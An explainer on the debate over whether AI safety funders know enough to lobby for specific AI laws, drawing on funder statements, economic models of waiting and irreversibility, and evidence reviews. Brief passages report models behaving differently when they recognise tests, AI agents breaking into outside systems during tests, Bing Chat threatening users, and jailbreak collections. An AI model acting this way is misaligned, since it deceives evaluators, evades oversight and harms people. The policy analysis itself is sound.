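# Whether AI Safety Knows Enough About Good Policy to Lobby Now

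## How the question arose among AI safety funders

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, disagree about whether they know enough to ask governments for particular laws. Most people in the dispute accept the danger. But someone can be confident that a future AI system might help someone build a biological weapon, or might escape its developers' control, without knowing whether a licence or a reporting duty would make either less likely. A badly chosen law could even do harm, for instance by writing the wrong test into statute. The foundations, donors and advocacy groups that pay for the field's work have therefore split. Some would spend most of the money on research until the answers are firmer. Others think the answers are firm enough to start lobbying, and that legislatures move too slowly to wait.

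### Terms

*Lobbying* here means asking lawmakers or officials to adopt or reject a specific measure, for example by urging a senator to vote for a bill on AI audits. *Advocacy* is the wider work of promoting a policy, including lobbying, public campaigns and election spending. A television advertisement for a candidate who favours AI regulation is advocacy but not lobbying, because it doesn't ask lawmakers or officials to do anything.

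Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs, and the total is the model's training compute. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. For example, a legislature might require safety tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). *Licensing* requires a company to get an authority's permission before training or releasing certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a new medicine. A *disclosure rule* lets a company proceed without permission but requires it to publish its safety plans or report incidents. A developer whose model had broken into another firm's network might, for example, have to tell a state agency within a fixed number of days.

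US tax law pushes research and lobbying into separate organisations. An ordinary charity, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, can offer donors a tax deduction, but it must keep lobbying to a minor share of its work and stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without that limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction, and many foundations find it hard to give to one. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates, and it must name its donors. Funders can therefore pay for research easily, but paying for lobbying often requires a different organisation and different donors.

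### What the largest funder has said

Much of the argument can be followed through one organisation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It advises donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has made grants on AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI) since about 2015. Luke Muehlhauser led that work for years.

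In July 2021, Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* explained why his team struggled to spend its money. (Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.) The team had found few of the "intermediate goals" it was looking for, such as policies or institutions that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours on the question with other experienced people in the field, and he reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought the field might agree less than it had a few years before, though he acknowledged that it now had more experienced people, and so more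 opinions.

He therefore advised people to build skill and credibility for an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which the decisive choices would be made. He guessed that it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He also encouraged research on strategy, but warned that several people, including himself, had tried it for years with few results. One reader objected in the comments that hardly anyone had tried, saying they had seen almost no ordinary strategic planning, such as listing the plausible goals or working through scenarios.

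MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, cited Muehlhauser on the lack of clarity and set out to reduce it. In October and November 2022 they sent questions to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Among other things, they asked how respondents would feel about money going to each of 53 possible goals.

By April 2023 Muehlhauser had changed his position. He still thought that the United States generally over-regulates, but he considered ambitious regulation of AI warranted because half of the field's own experts thought it had a reasonable chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. He published twelve policy goals that he "tentatively" expected to improve the odds. He wanted security features built into the most advanced chips, a register of where those chips are, licences for anyone assembling very large clusters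 of them, and a way to shut such clusters down quickly. Developers of the most capable models would need a licence to build them, and would have to protect them against theft and have them tested, in part by an independent auditor. He also wanted export controls on the models, incident reporting, clearer liability for harm, an antitrust exemption so that companies could work together on safety, and public money for safety research and defensive information security.

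He gave the caveats almost as much space as the ideas. He wrote that none of the twelve had received enough scrutiny, and that any could turn out to be harmful on further analysis or once in force. To his knowledge, nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail for immediate use, and a reader who agreed with him would still not know exactly what to advocate, or how. The list marked a shift from not knowing which direction policy should take to thinking these ideas were probably right, but it gave lobbyists no specific bill to promote.

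In a later forum post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser instead called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would really reduce the risk, and he encouraged people who expect catastrophe to argue their case loudly. He also doubted how much argument could achieve while the evidence for the risks "and their mitigations" was so unclear and AI failures had killed so few people. Most of the concrete progress he could point to, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. On this account, political will and knowledge are both lacking, and a campaign can supply only political will.

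Since 2025 the organisation itself has described its aims in broader terms than those of the 2023 list. Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, a job notice that closed in October 2025, set four initial goals for its new advisers: more transparency about what the most advanced systems can do, security standards for those systems, evaluations of their risks to national security, and more capacity in institutions to anticipate such risks. The list does not include licences. Coefficient Giving said it expected its priorities to shift with the technology and the politics, but it did not say whether new evidence or a less receptive Washington explained the milder list. The advisers would help with "engagement and advocacy work", and the organisation did not expect them to have to register as lobbyists.

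Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, shows that the doubts of 2023 had not gone away. It asked for projects to develop and vet government policies in enough detail for policymakers to debate and implement them, and said that promising ideas "typically need more development and debate". In July 2026 Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and technology, took over Coefficient Giving's US policy work from Muehlhauser. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he described the job of philanthropy as "making sure there are well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and people able to debate the tradeoffs. *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, the advertisement for his new team, emphasized stronger institutions and cross-party coalitions that would outlast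 a change of government. Each new grantmaker would hand out tens of millions of dollars a year.

Coefficient Giving has taken a middle position. It now pays to prepare for legislation on a scale few would have expected in 2021, but has not publicly tied itself to a particular bill. Its sense of urgency has grown much faster than the set of policies it calls for. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. By the autumn of 2026 it was on course to pass $1 billion for the year, largely because its leaders think transformative AI may be only a few years away. Most of this money pays for research and training, so these totals are a poor guide to its spending on lobbying.

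### The case for advocating at once

In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that AI governance had done enough preparatory research and needed more advocacy. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong safety legislation, including its own model bill. He counted roughly three people researching US AI governance for every one doing advocacy, and thought the ratio should be reversed. He said researchers already understood why companies are tempted to release models before testing them properly, and that the remaining work was to change those incentives through politics.

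He answered three types of reasons that he said people give for waiting: they are unsure that the policies would help, the movement has not yet learned to advocate well, and it has too few senior political people to staff a large campaign.

He said the better policy proposals would all make a developer check with at least one other party, perhaps an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before deploying a model that cost billions. One can be sure that a second opinion is better than none, he argued, without being sure which proposal is best. He put the cost of the Center's own strict programme at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion a year for the industry, under 1% of the industry's 2025 revenue. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of averting a billion deaths, which has an expected value of $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million.

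The multiplication is correct, but the result depends entirely on the 0.1%, which is an assumption. Someone who suspects that a given rule would do nothing or cause harm has no reason to assume a positive number. Green-Lowe replied that by 2025 skeptics should have to specify the harm they expected. He considered several possible harms, including companies moving abroad and a few large companies dominating the market, and judged each unlikely or small compared with the risk.

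He treated inexperience as a reason to begin. Most people who understand the technical risks are computer scientists or philosophers, and he thought they would learn politics only by doing it, as doctors learn medicine by treating patients. Those worried about making mistakes could start with less controversial measures or in state legislatures. He blamed the shortage of senior people on funding, arguing that experienced lobbyists with mortgages do not join a group that has only a year's money. He wanted donors to commit for several years and pay for recruiters and training.

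All this was based on a timetable. He estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 would not produce working regulations until around October 2027, because Congress would have to pass it and an agency would have to hire staff and write the rules. If that support still had to be built, which would take perhaps three years, the date would be 2030.

He had an interest in the conclusion, since he was asking for money for groups like his own. But his staffing ratio may have understated how far researchers outnumber advocates. A former member of the Center's staff thought five researchers to one advocate was more realistic, and guessed that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of all AI safety funding, or some $20 million a year out of $800 million, with a plausible range from 1% to 15%. These are rough counts. Institutes such as RAND publish research and also work closely with officials,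 so any ratio depends on how they are classified.

The Center ran out of money and closed in 2025. The former staff member blamed both the Center and the funders. The Center had hired too quickly, put people in roles that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise, and two of its founding team left early amid disagreements over direction. The funders, by this account, asked more of advocacy groups than of research groups, partly because they feared that a clumsy campaign would entrench a flawed law or turn AI safety into a partisan cause. They also employed about four academic researchers for every expert in advocacy.

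Reviewers of a draft persuaded the former staff member that the Center's own failings had contributed more to its closure than the draft had acknowledged. Other advocacy groups had not visibly struggled to raise money. The closure is therefore weak evidence that funders had rejected lobbying itself. The Center's record is also weak evidence that lobbying works. After more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three edits to draft bills that the Center judged important, the former staff member said of its overall impact, "we don't really know".

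### Money in the 2026 elections

Within about a year the sums had grown much larger, and most of the new money went to election campaigns. The industry's side organised first. Fortune (2025) reported that a group called Leading the Future announced in August 2025 that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who support them. Its backers included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, funded a group on the other side, Public First, along with other supporters of AI safety and Anthropic itself.

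After the November 2026 midterms, a syndicated report in NDTV Profit said that Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Both figures are approximate, because Public First supplied its own and the report cited no federal filing for either. Filings would not show where all the money came from anyway. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, passes money to super PACs without disclosing its source, and the law that requires super PACs to name their donors does not extend to the donors of such a group.

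If the figures are accurate, Public First spent about three times as much in one election as the Center's former staff member thought the whole field spent on direct advocacy in a year. The comparison is loose, because paying for a candidate's advertisements differs from asking Congress for a particular rule. Funders also need to know less about policy to spend on elections, since they can back a candidate who favours oversight without having settled on a compute threshold or a licence requirement.

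The effect of this spending is harder to judge. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, against 41 of Leading the Future's 48 with two races still uncalled, but Leading the Future had backed many people in safe seats. The two groups opposed each other directly in June, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but his defeat mobilised AI safety supporters and OpenAI's employees protested, after which Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. The spending also did not guarantee that candidates would agree with donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders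 oppose.

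## Acting now or waiting: a simple model of the decision

A donor who has helped elect a sympathetic senator still has to decide what to ask for and when. Asking for a licensing law this year means relying on what people know now. Waiting would give researchers time to learn more, but by then the senator may have left office or lost interest. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly about land, factories and pollution, and their results support arguments on both sides of the AI dispute.

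### Why waiting can have value

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a paper on whether to preserve or develop natural land, and Claude Henry published one on irreversible investments. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out a simple version of the problem. An owner can develop a tract of land in either of two periods or leave it wild, and development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know what the land will be worth in the second period, but will by the time it begins.

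Suppose that in the second period a developed valley would be worth $7 million, and a wild one either $1 million or $11 million, with equal odds. The wild valley is worth $6 million on average, so an owner who compares averages would develop at once. An owner who waits can keep the valley wild if it turns out to be worth $11 million and develop it if not, which yields $9 million on average. The extra $2 million, compared with developing at once, is the *option value* of waiting. Developing at once makes sense only if it earns over $2 million more in the first period than leaving the land alone.

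If D and W are the second-period values of developed and wild land, the option value is E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]), where E means the average over all possible outcomes. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning D and W does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the same argument about business investment in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs $900 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year on for either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds now can expect revenue worth $1,100 today and a profit of $200, so the project passes the usual test of positive expected profit. But a firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price rises. It then has an even chance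 of a $750 profit and otherwise loses nothing. That is worth about $341 today, so the firm should wait even though building now would be a good investment.

Fisher showed that the land problem and the factory problem are mathematically the same. In both, waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still choose afterwards.

A law, like the developed valley, can be hard to undo. *Lock-in* means that a rule stays in force for this reason even after people know it is poor. If Congress passes a badly designed AI law and then can't find the votes to amend it, the advocates who pushed for it early have given up the chance to ask for something better. But the argument for waiting fails if researchers learn nothing useful in the meantime, or if Congress has lost interest by the time they learn it.

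### Harm that nobody can undo

The same reasoning can favour acting early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that pollution policy usually involves irreversible losses whether regulators act or wait. A power company that installs scrubbers to meet a new rule cannot recover the money, which is a reason to learn more before requiring them. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, and damage to an ecosystem can be permanent. These losses are a reason to act even when an ordinary cost-benefit calculation comes out against acting.

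His simplest model shows how much the cost of cutting emissions can matter when society can never recover it. The model assumes that the harm from each unit of pollution varies at random over time. Without this random variation, society should cut emissions as soon as the future harm from an extra unit matches the cost of preventing it. With random variation, society should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that cost, where γ is a number above 1 that gets smaller as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the harm and typical yearly swings of 20%, γ is 2, so the harm has to be twice the cost. With swings of 40%, it has to be about 3.7 times the cost.

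The answer changes with the model's assumptions. Pindyck described an earlier model, by Kolstad, in which pollution is permanent. If society can recover the cost of a policy, the prospect of learning more is a reason to pollute less in the meantime. If it can't recover all of the cost, uncertainty may be a reason to pollute either less or more. The economist Charles Sims wrote that political inflexibility, like sunk costs, makes a policy hard to undo, and that this often favors weaker policy more than irreversible damage favors stronger policy.

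That finding applies to AI only if the worst damage from AI is no more permanent than the damage in the environmental models, and some of it may be far more permanent. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, cannot recall the copies if someone later finds a dangerous use for them. A catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would leave few people able to use whatever they had learned by waiting. People who fear such outcomes will say that a bad law can at least be repaired in principle. Skeptics will answer that the permanence of a catastrophe is no reason to pass a law they doubt would prevent it.

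### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting may also reduce the power to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this argument in a 1980 book, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, society can steer it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". Green-Lowe made a similar point about AI in 2025. He thought effective rules had to be in place while AI companies were still small enough for the federal government to control, and before the armed forces came to depend on their products.

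According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted people to favour decisions that they could correct, and to keep several technical options open. He preferred many small plants to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The largest AI data centres are a clear example of what he warned against. He did not conclude that governments should regulate every new technology early. For statutes, his advice points to a *revisable rule*, one with a built-in way to change it, such as a review date, an expiry date or an agency's power to amend it.

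Regulation since 1980 has worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Governments began to regulate car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they still brought it under control, because exhaust consists of known substances that familiar kinds of regulation could handle. Nobody can calculate the risks of nuclear power and civil aviation well, but regulators managed them because a limited number of competent organisations ran the plants and aircraft and could build in several layers of protection.

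The article also lists harder cases, including risks with newly discovered causes and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI looks like one of these. But only a few companies can train the largest models, which makes control easier, as it did with reactors. The article counts catching up later, as happened with cars, as a success only if the damage doesn't cause a sudden collapse or an irreversible change in the meantime.

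### Slowing a technology in order to learn

Economists have since built models of this problem with AI in mind. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can move each of its sectors from an old technology to a new, faster-growing one. The new technology may bring a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, and a more powerful technology does more damage. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

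A planner who wants the best result for society should move a sector to the new technology only when the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss is the chance that disaster strikes now, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times what the economy would then lose. As years pass without a disaster, the chance of one falls and the planner moves more sectors to the new technology, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

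To show the speed this implies, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It causes damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched can't go back. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster lower its probability from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%, compared with 2% for the old technology.

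The better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Its potential damage grows with its power, and when output is growing quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little by comparison. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology produces in output, the better technology should spread faster instead.

Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using it can slow them down, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date is better than no regulation. They note that a regulator would need some idea of which sectors those are.

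Acemoglu and Lensman's paper supports the case for regulating soon, since in it the cautious course is to restrict the technology first and relax later. But they leave out the possibility that the restriction becomes hard to lift. Their planner changes course freely whenever beliefs change, which no legislature can do. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) found that learning about harms by using AI generally favours faster adoption, because problems surface sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if users can later give the technology up.

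### A two-period model of lobbying

None of these models has a lobbyist in it. The model below does. It is this reference's own illustration, and its round numbers show how the parts interact rather than estimating anything. Advocates can get a rule passed now, or wait for the second of two periods and try then. Six quantities and one cost matter:

- p is the probability that the rule is good.
- G is the benefit of a good rule in each period it is in force, and B is the cost of a bad one.
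- s is the chance that people learn, by the end of the first period, whether the rule is good or bad.
- r is the chance that legislators then fix a rule that they know to be bad.
- w is the chance that the rule can still pass in the second period.
- K is the credibility that advocates lose if the rule they campaigned for is bad.

The value of acting now is the sum of the two periods, less the expected loss of credibility:

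Acting = pG − (1−p)B + pG − (1−p)(1−sr)B − (1−p)K

A bad rule does its full damage in the first period. It also does damage in the second period unless people have learned that it is bad and legislators have fixed it. The chance that both happen is s times r.

Advocates who wait get nothing in the first period. With probability w they can still act in the second. If they have learned the truth by then, they pass the rule only if it is good. If not, they pass it only if it looks worthwhile on average:

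Waiting = w[s·pG + (1−s)·max(0, pG − (1−p)B)]

Let p = 0.6, G = 10, B = 15, s = 0.5, w = 0.5 and K = 0. A single period under the rule is then an even bet, because the expected benefit of 6 equals the expected cost of 6. The values for several cases are:

| Case | Acting | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rules rarely get fixed (r = 0.2) | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Legislators always fix a rule they know to be bad (r = 1) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
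| r = 1, and a bad rule costs credibility (K = 5) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| r = 1 and K = 0, and the rule can certainly pass later (w = 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With these numbers and K = 0, acting is worth 3r and waiting is worth 3w, so the choice depends on whether a bad law is easier to fix than a missed chance is to recover. Better research (a higher s) raises the value of waiting, and it raises the value of acting in the same proportion because it also helps legislators find out that a law needs fixing. It can widen the gap but doesn't change which option is better. Credibility can change that. If legislators always fix bad rules and w is 0.5, acting is better as long as K is below 3.75.

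The answer is very sensitive to p, about which Muehlhauser was tentative in 2023 and Green-Lowe was confident in 2025. With K at 0 and w at 0.5, acting beats waiting at p = 0.7 by about 5.5 to 2.4, even if legislators rarely fix bad rules (r = 0.2). At p = 0.5, waiting beats acting by 1.25 to −1.25, even if legislators always fix them (r = 1). The break-even value of p is about 0.62 when r is 0.2 and about 0.56 when r is 1. People who disagree about p by more than a few points may therefore disagree about whether to act now, even if they agree about how often legislators fix bad rules.

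Acting now can be better than waiting when a rule has a smaller downside. Suppose a modest measure has G = 3 and B = 2, with p = 0.6, r = 0.2 and the other values as before. Acting is worth about 2.1 and waiting 0.7. Pindyck noted that governments can often begin with policies of limited scope while they learn. Advocates can take the modest rule's benefits now and still pursue a stronger rule later, unless legislators treat the modest one as settling the issue.

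### What the model leaves out

The formula for acting assumes the law has passed, but lobbying may fail. Suppose advocates have a one-in-four chance of passing the rule now and can try again later if they lose. If r is 1, w is 0.5 and K is 0, trying now is worth 0.25 × 3.0 + 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.9, against 1.5 for waiting. They should still try, though the gain is much smaller than if passage were certain. If a public defeat would do more than 0.5 of damage to their reputation or the rule's later prospects, they should wait.

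The model also has no term for lasting harm from a period without regulation. Suppose that going without a good rule in the first period causes an extra loss of 1.5 in the second that nobody can then prevent. The value of waiting falls from 1.5 to 0.6, which equals the value of acting when r is 0.2. A loss of 1.5 is small next to the 10 that a good rule is worth in each period, so even a modest irreversible harm can cancel the advantage of waiting in the case that most favours it.

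Both formulas assume the same chance of learning, which may be wrong. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper assumed information arrives with time, whatever the owner does with the land. An *evidence-seeking rule*, whose main purpose is to produce information that later rules need, breaks that assumption. With r and w both at 0.5 and K at 0, acting and waiting tie at 1.5. If having the rule in force raises s to 0.8, the value of acting rises to 2.4. A rule that froze one method of testing into law might lower s instead, and waiting would then be worth more than acting.

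The model also assumes that politics won't change while advocates wait. Opponents may use that time to pass their own laws, such as a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject (*preemption*). Advocates would then start from a worse position. They might also misjudge how long a period lasts. On Green-Lowe's timetable, even a bill with massive support takes more than two years to produce working rules. If AI systems become dangerous sooner than that, a campaign that begins in the second period will be too late.

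### The trillion-dollar calculation

Green-Lowe's estimate that a strict rule could be worth $1 trillion seems at first to make this analysis unnecessary. On his figures, the rule would repay a year's costs if it cut the chance of a billion deaths by about one in a million. Even if his figure for compliance costs were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the conclusion would be the same.

But a bad rule might make the catastrophe more likely, for example by moving development to less careful companies, or by satisfying Congress with a weak test when it might otherwise have adopted a good one. Suppose the rule has a 60% chance of being good, and that it cuts the chance of catastrophe by Green-Lowe's 0.1 percentage points if it is good and raises it by 0.15 points if it is bad. The good outcome contributes 0.6 × $1 trillion, or $600 billion, and the bad outcome subtracts 0.4 × $1.5 trillion, also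 $600 billion, so the total is zero. G and B are in the same proportion in the worked example above, and multiplying both by the same large number doesn't change the choice between acting and waiting.

Green-Lowe thought it made no sense to expect a reasonably flexible bill to turn harmful soon after passing. He wrote that an obsolete bill might leave companies with some pointless duties, but it would have protected the public until then. He also doubted that waiting would make a law easier to design, since he expected the technology to change faster. If he is right that a bad rule wastes only money, B is about $1 billion a year and G is $1 trillion, so acting now is better even if the rule has one chance in a hundred of working. If a bad rule can raise the risk of catastrophe even slightly, the billion lives count on both sides of the calculation, and advocates need evidence about what the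 particular rule would do.

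## What is known about which rules would help

A person can be certain that AI is dangerous and still have little idea of p, the probability in the two-period model that a particular rule is good. Similarly, a town council may know that drivers keep killing pedestrians on the main street, but not whether a lower speed limit would make drivers slow down, whether to set the limit at 20 or 30 miles an hour, or whether drivers would switch to a side street that runs past a school.

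Advocates of an AI rule likewise need to know that a hazard exists, that this type of rule reduces it, where to set the rule, and what side effects it has. Better evidence of the hazard raises the stakes but hardly changes p, the probability that the rule is good, because p depends on the rule's effect, settings and side effects.

### How strong the evidence is

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science of AI risk for policymakers. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 started the series, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition, which covers work published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly and evidence about them arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed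 to serious harm. They don't say how governments should resolve this dilemma, because the report does not make policy recommendations.

Their review gives the most support to the claim that hazards exist, though the evidence is uneven. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and hackers use it in real attacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. For biological weapons and for loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, the evidence comes mostly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This was a reason for caution, but it did not show that the models would help. Bengio and colleagues also judged that the systems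 of 2025 could not yet cause a loss of control. More evidence has come since, notably when AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. However, the only randomised laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology used models from mid-2025.

There is much less evidence that any type of rule reduces these hazards. Some safety techniques work in the laboratory. Researchers have found, for example, that removing dangerous material from the data a model learns from can keep it from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Attackers now find it harder to trick models into harmful answers, but one project still collected more than 60,000 successful attempts. Even when a technique is good, a law has to make companies use it properly. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage serious risks, but there are no standardised outside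 audits of whether the companies follow them. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. The EU, South Korea and California have made some of these practices legal duties, but too recently for Bengio and colleagues to assess the duties' effect.

Any rule that relies on testing models before release has the same weaknesses as the tests. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as before on standard tests, so an auditor relying on those scores would have missed the problem.

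Evidence about where a rule should set its threshold is weaker still. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Meta both had a risk level called "high". OpenAI required security controls and safeguards for a model that reached it, while Meta would not release such a model. The developer xAI based its thresholds on scores on public tests. Companies in aviation and nuclear power often have to meet numerical limits on risk, but AI companies typically don't set themselves any, and there is no established way to check whether the risk a developer accepts before release is acceptable. A legislator who wanted to write industry practice into law would first have to choose between conflicting practices.

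Claims about the side effects of AI rules, such as companies moving abroad, are based mostly on argument. Nobody has been able to measure these effects for frontier AI, because few binding rules have been in force long enough to have any.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published an article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". They wrote that governments should hold evidence of the risks to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policy. Others used similar language that year against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to adopt and follow safety plans. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying policy had to rest on empirical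 evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to wait until people understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the harms that researchers find hardest to study. They gave several reasons:

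- Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the same model may still describe that group in subtly different terms.
- A record without disasters proves little about rare ones. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before the one that destroyed it.
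- AI researchers come from a narrow range of backgrounds. People who study fairness in Western countries, for instance, may overlook divisions of caste, religion and language that matter in India.
- The field values performance. In 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, performance came up far more often than users' rights or ethical principles.
- Companies that would have to obey the rules pay for much of the research and do a good deal of it themselves.

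*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those working on ethics, had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

Most of these biases would hide harm or delay its discovery, but funding can also encourage researchers to overstate it. Some researchers depend on funders such as Coefficient Giving, who already expect AI to be dangerous. Hiscott noted that leading figures at AI companies often stress the risks too, perhaps because regulators who believe them will turn to them for guidance.

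### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues compared the calls for more evidence about AI with earlier industry campaigns. They printed three passages urging restraint until the science was clearer, hid the subjects, and invited readers to guess which was about AI. One came from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, another from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the third from the 2024 letter by Lofgren and her colleagues. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose.

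The comparison is fair as a warning about motives. Each year of further study benefits an industry that expects regulation, so lawmakers should ask who is calling for more study. But a company's interest in delay doesn't make its argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues themselves say that the people calling for evidence are a diverse group.

The comparison is a weaker guide to policy. The tobacco dispute was mainly about whether the hazard existed. Once people accepted that cigarettes cause cancer, they knew that less smoking would mean fewer deaths. Accepting that carbon dioxide warms the planet likewise pointed to emitting less of it, and accepting that certain chemicals destroy the ozone layer pointed to replacing them. In each case people knew which quantity had to fall, but governments still had to decide how and how fast to reduce it, and they could get that wrong. Many smokers switched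 to low-tar cigarettes, believing they were safer, and then drew on them harder.

Accepting that AI is hazardous doesn't even settle what to regulate. If a model might help someone make a weapon, a government could require a licence, an audit or stronger safeguards on the model, or it could tighten checks on firms that sell biological materials. The tobacco comparison gives no reason to prefer one of these options over another.

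An article in Transformer raised a different objection to waiting for proof. If policy succeeds, people will never see an AI catastrophe, so the most convincing evidence can arrive only after a failure. The article suggested *if-then commitments*, in which a developer agrees in advance to have certain safeguards in place if its model gains a specified dangerous ability. Someone who doubts that the ability will ever appear can accept such a commitment because it requires little until then. The writer wanted governments to make companies adopt and keep these commitments, but thought it premature to fix their content in law because people did not yet know which abilities to look for, how to test for them or how to reduce the danger.

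### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because such rules help people understand the risks.

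They listed 15 goals for process regulation. One is a government institute that studies AI risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice. Nine concern records that developers of the most advanced systems would have to supply:

- an entry in a government register, even for systems they never release;
- a description of intended uses and basic facts, such as the system's scale;
- their own assessment of its risks;
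- an independent assessment;
- a plan for reducing risks to society;
- reports on how people use the system after release, and with what effects;
- an outline of their security measures;
- an account of the computing power they use;
- any procedure they have for shutting the system down.

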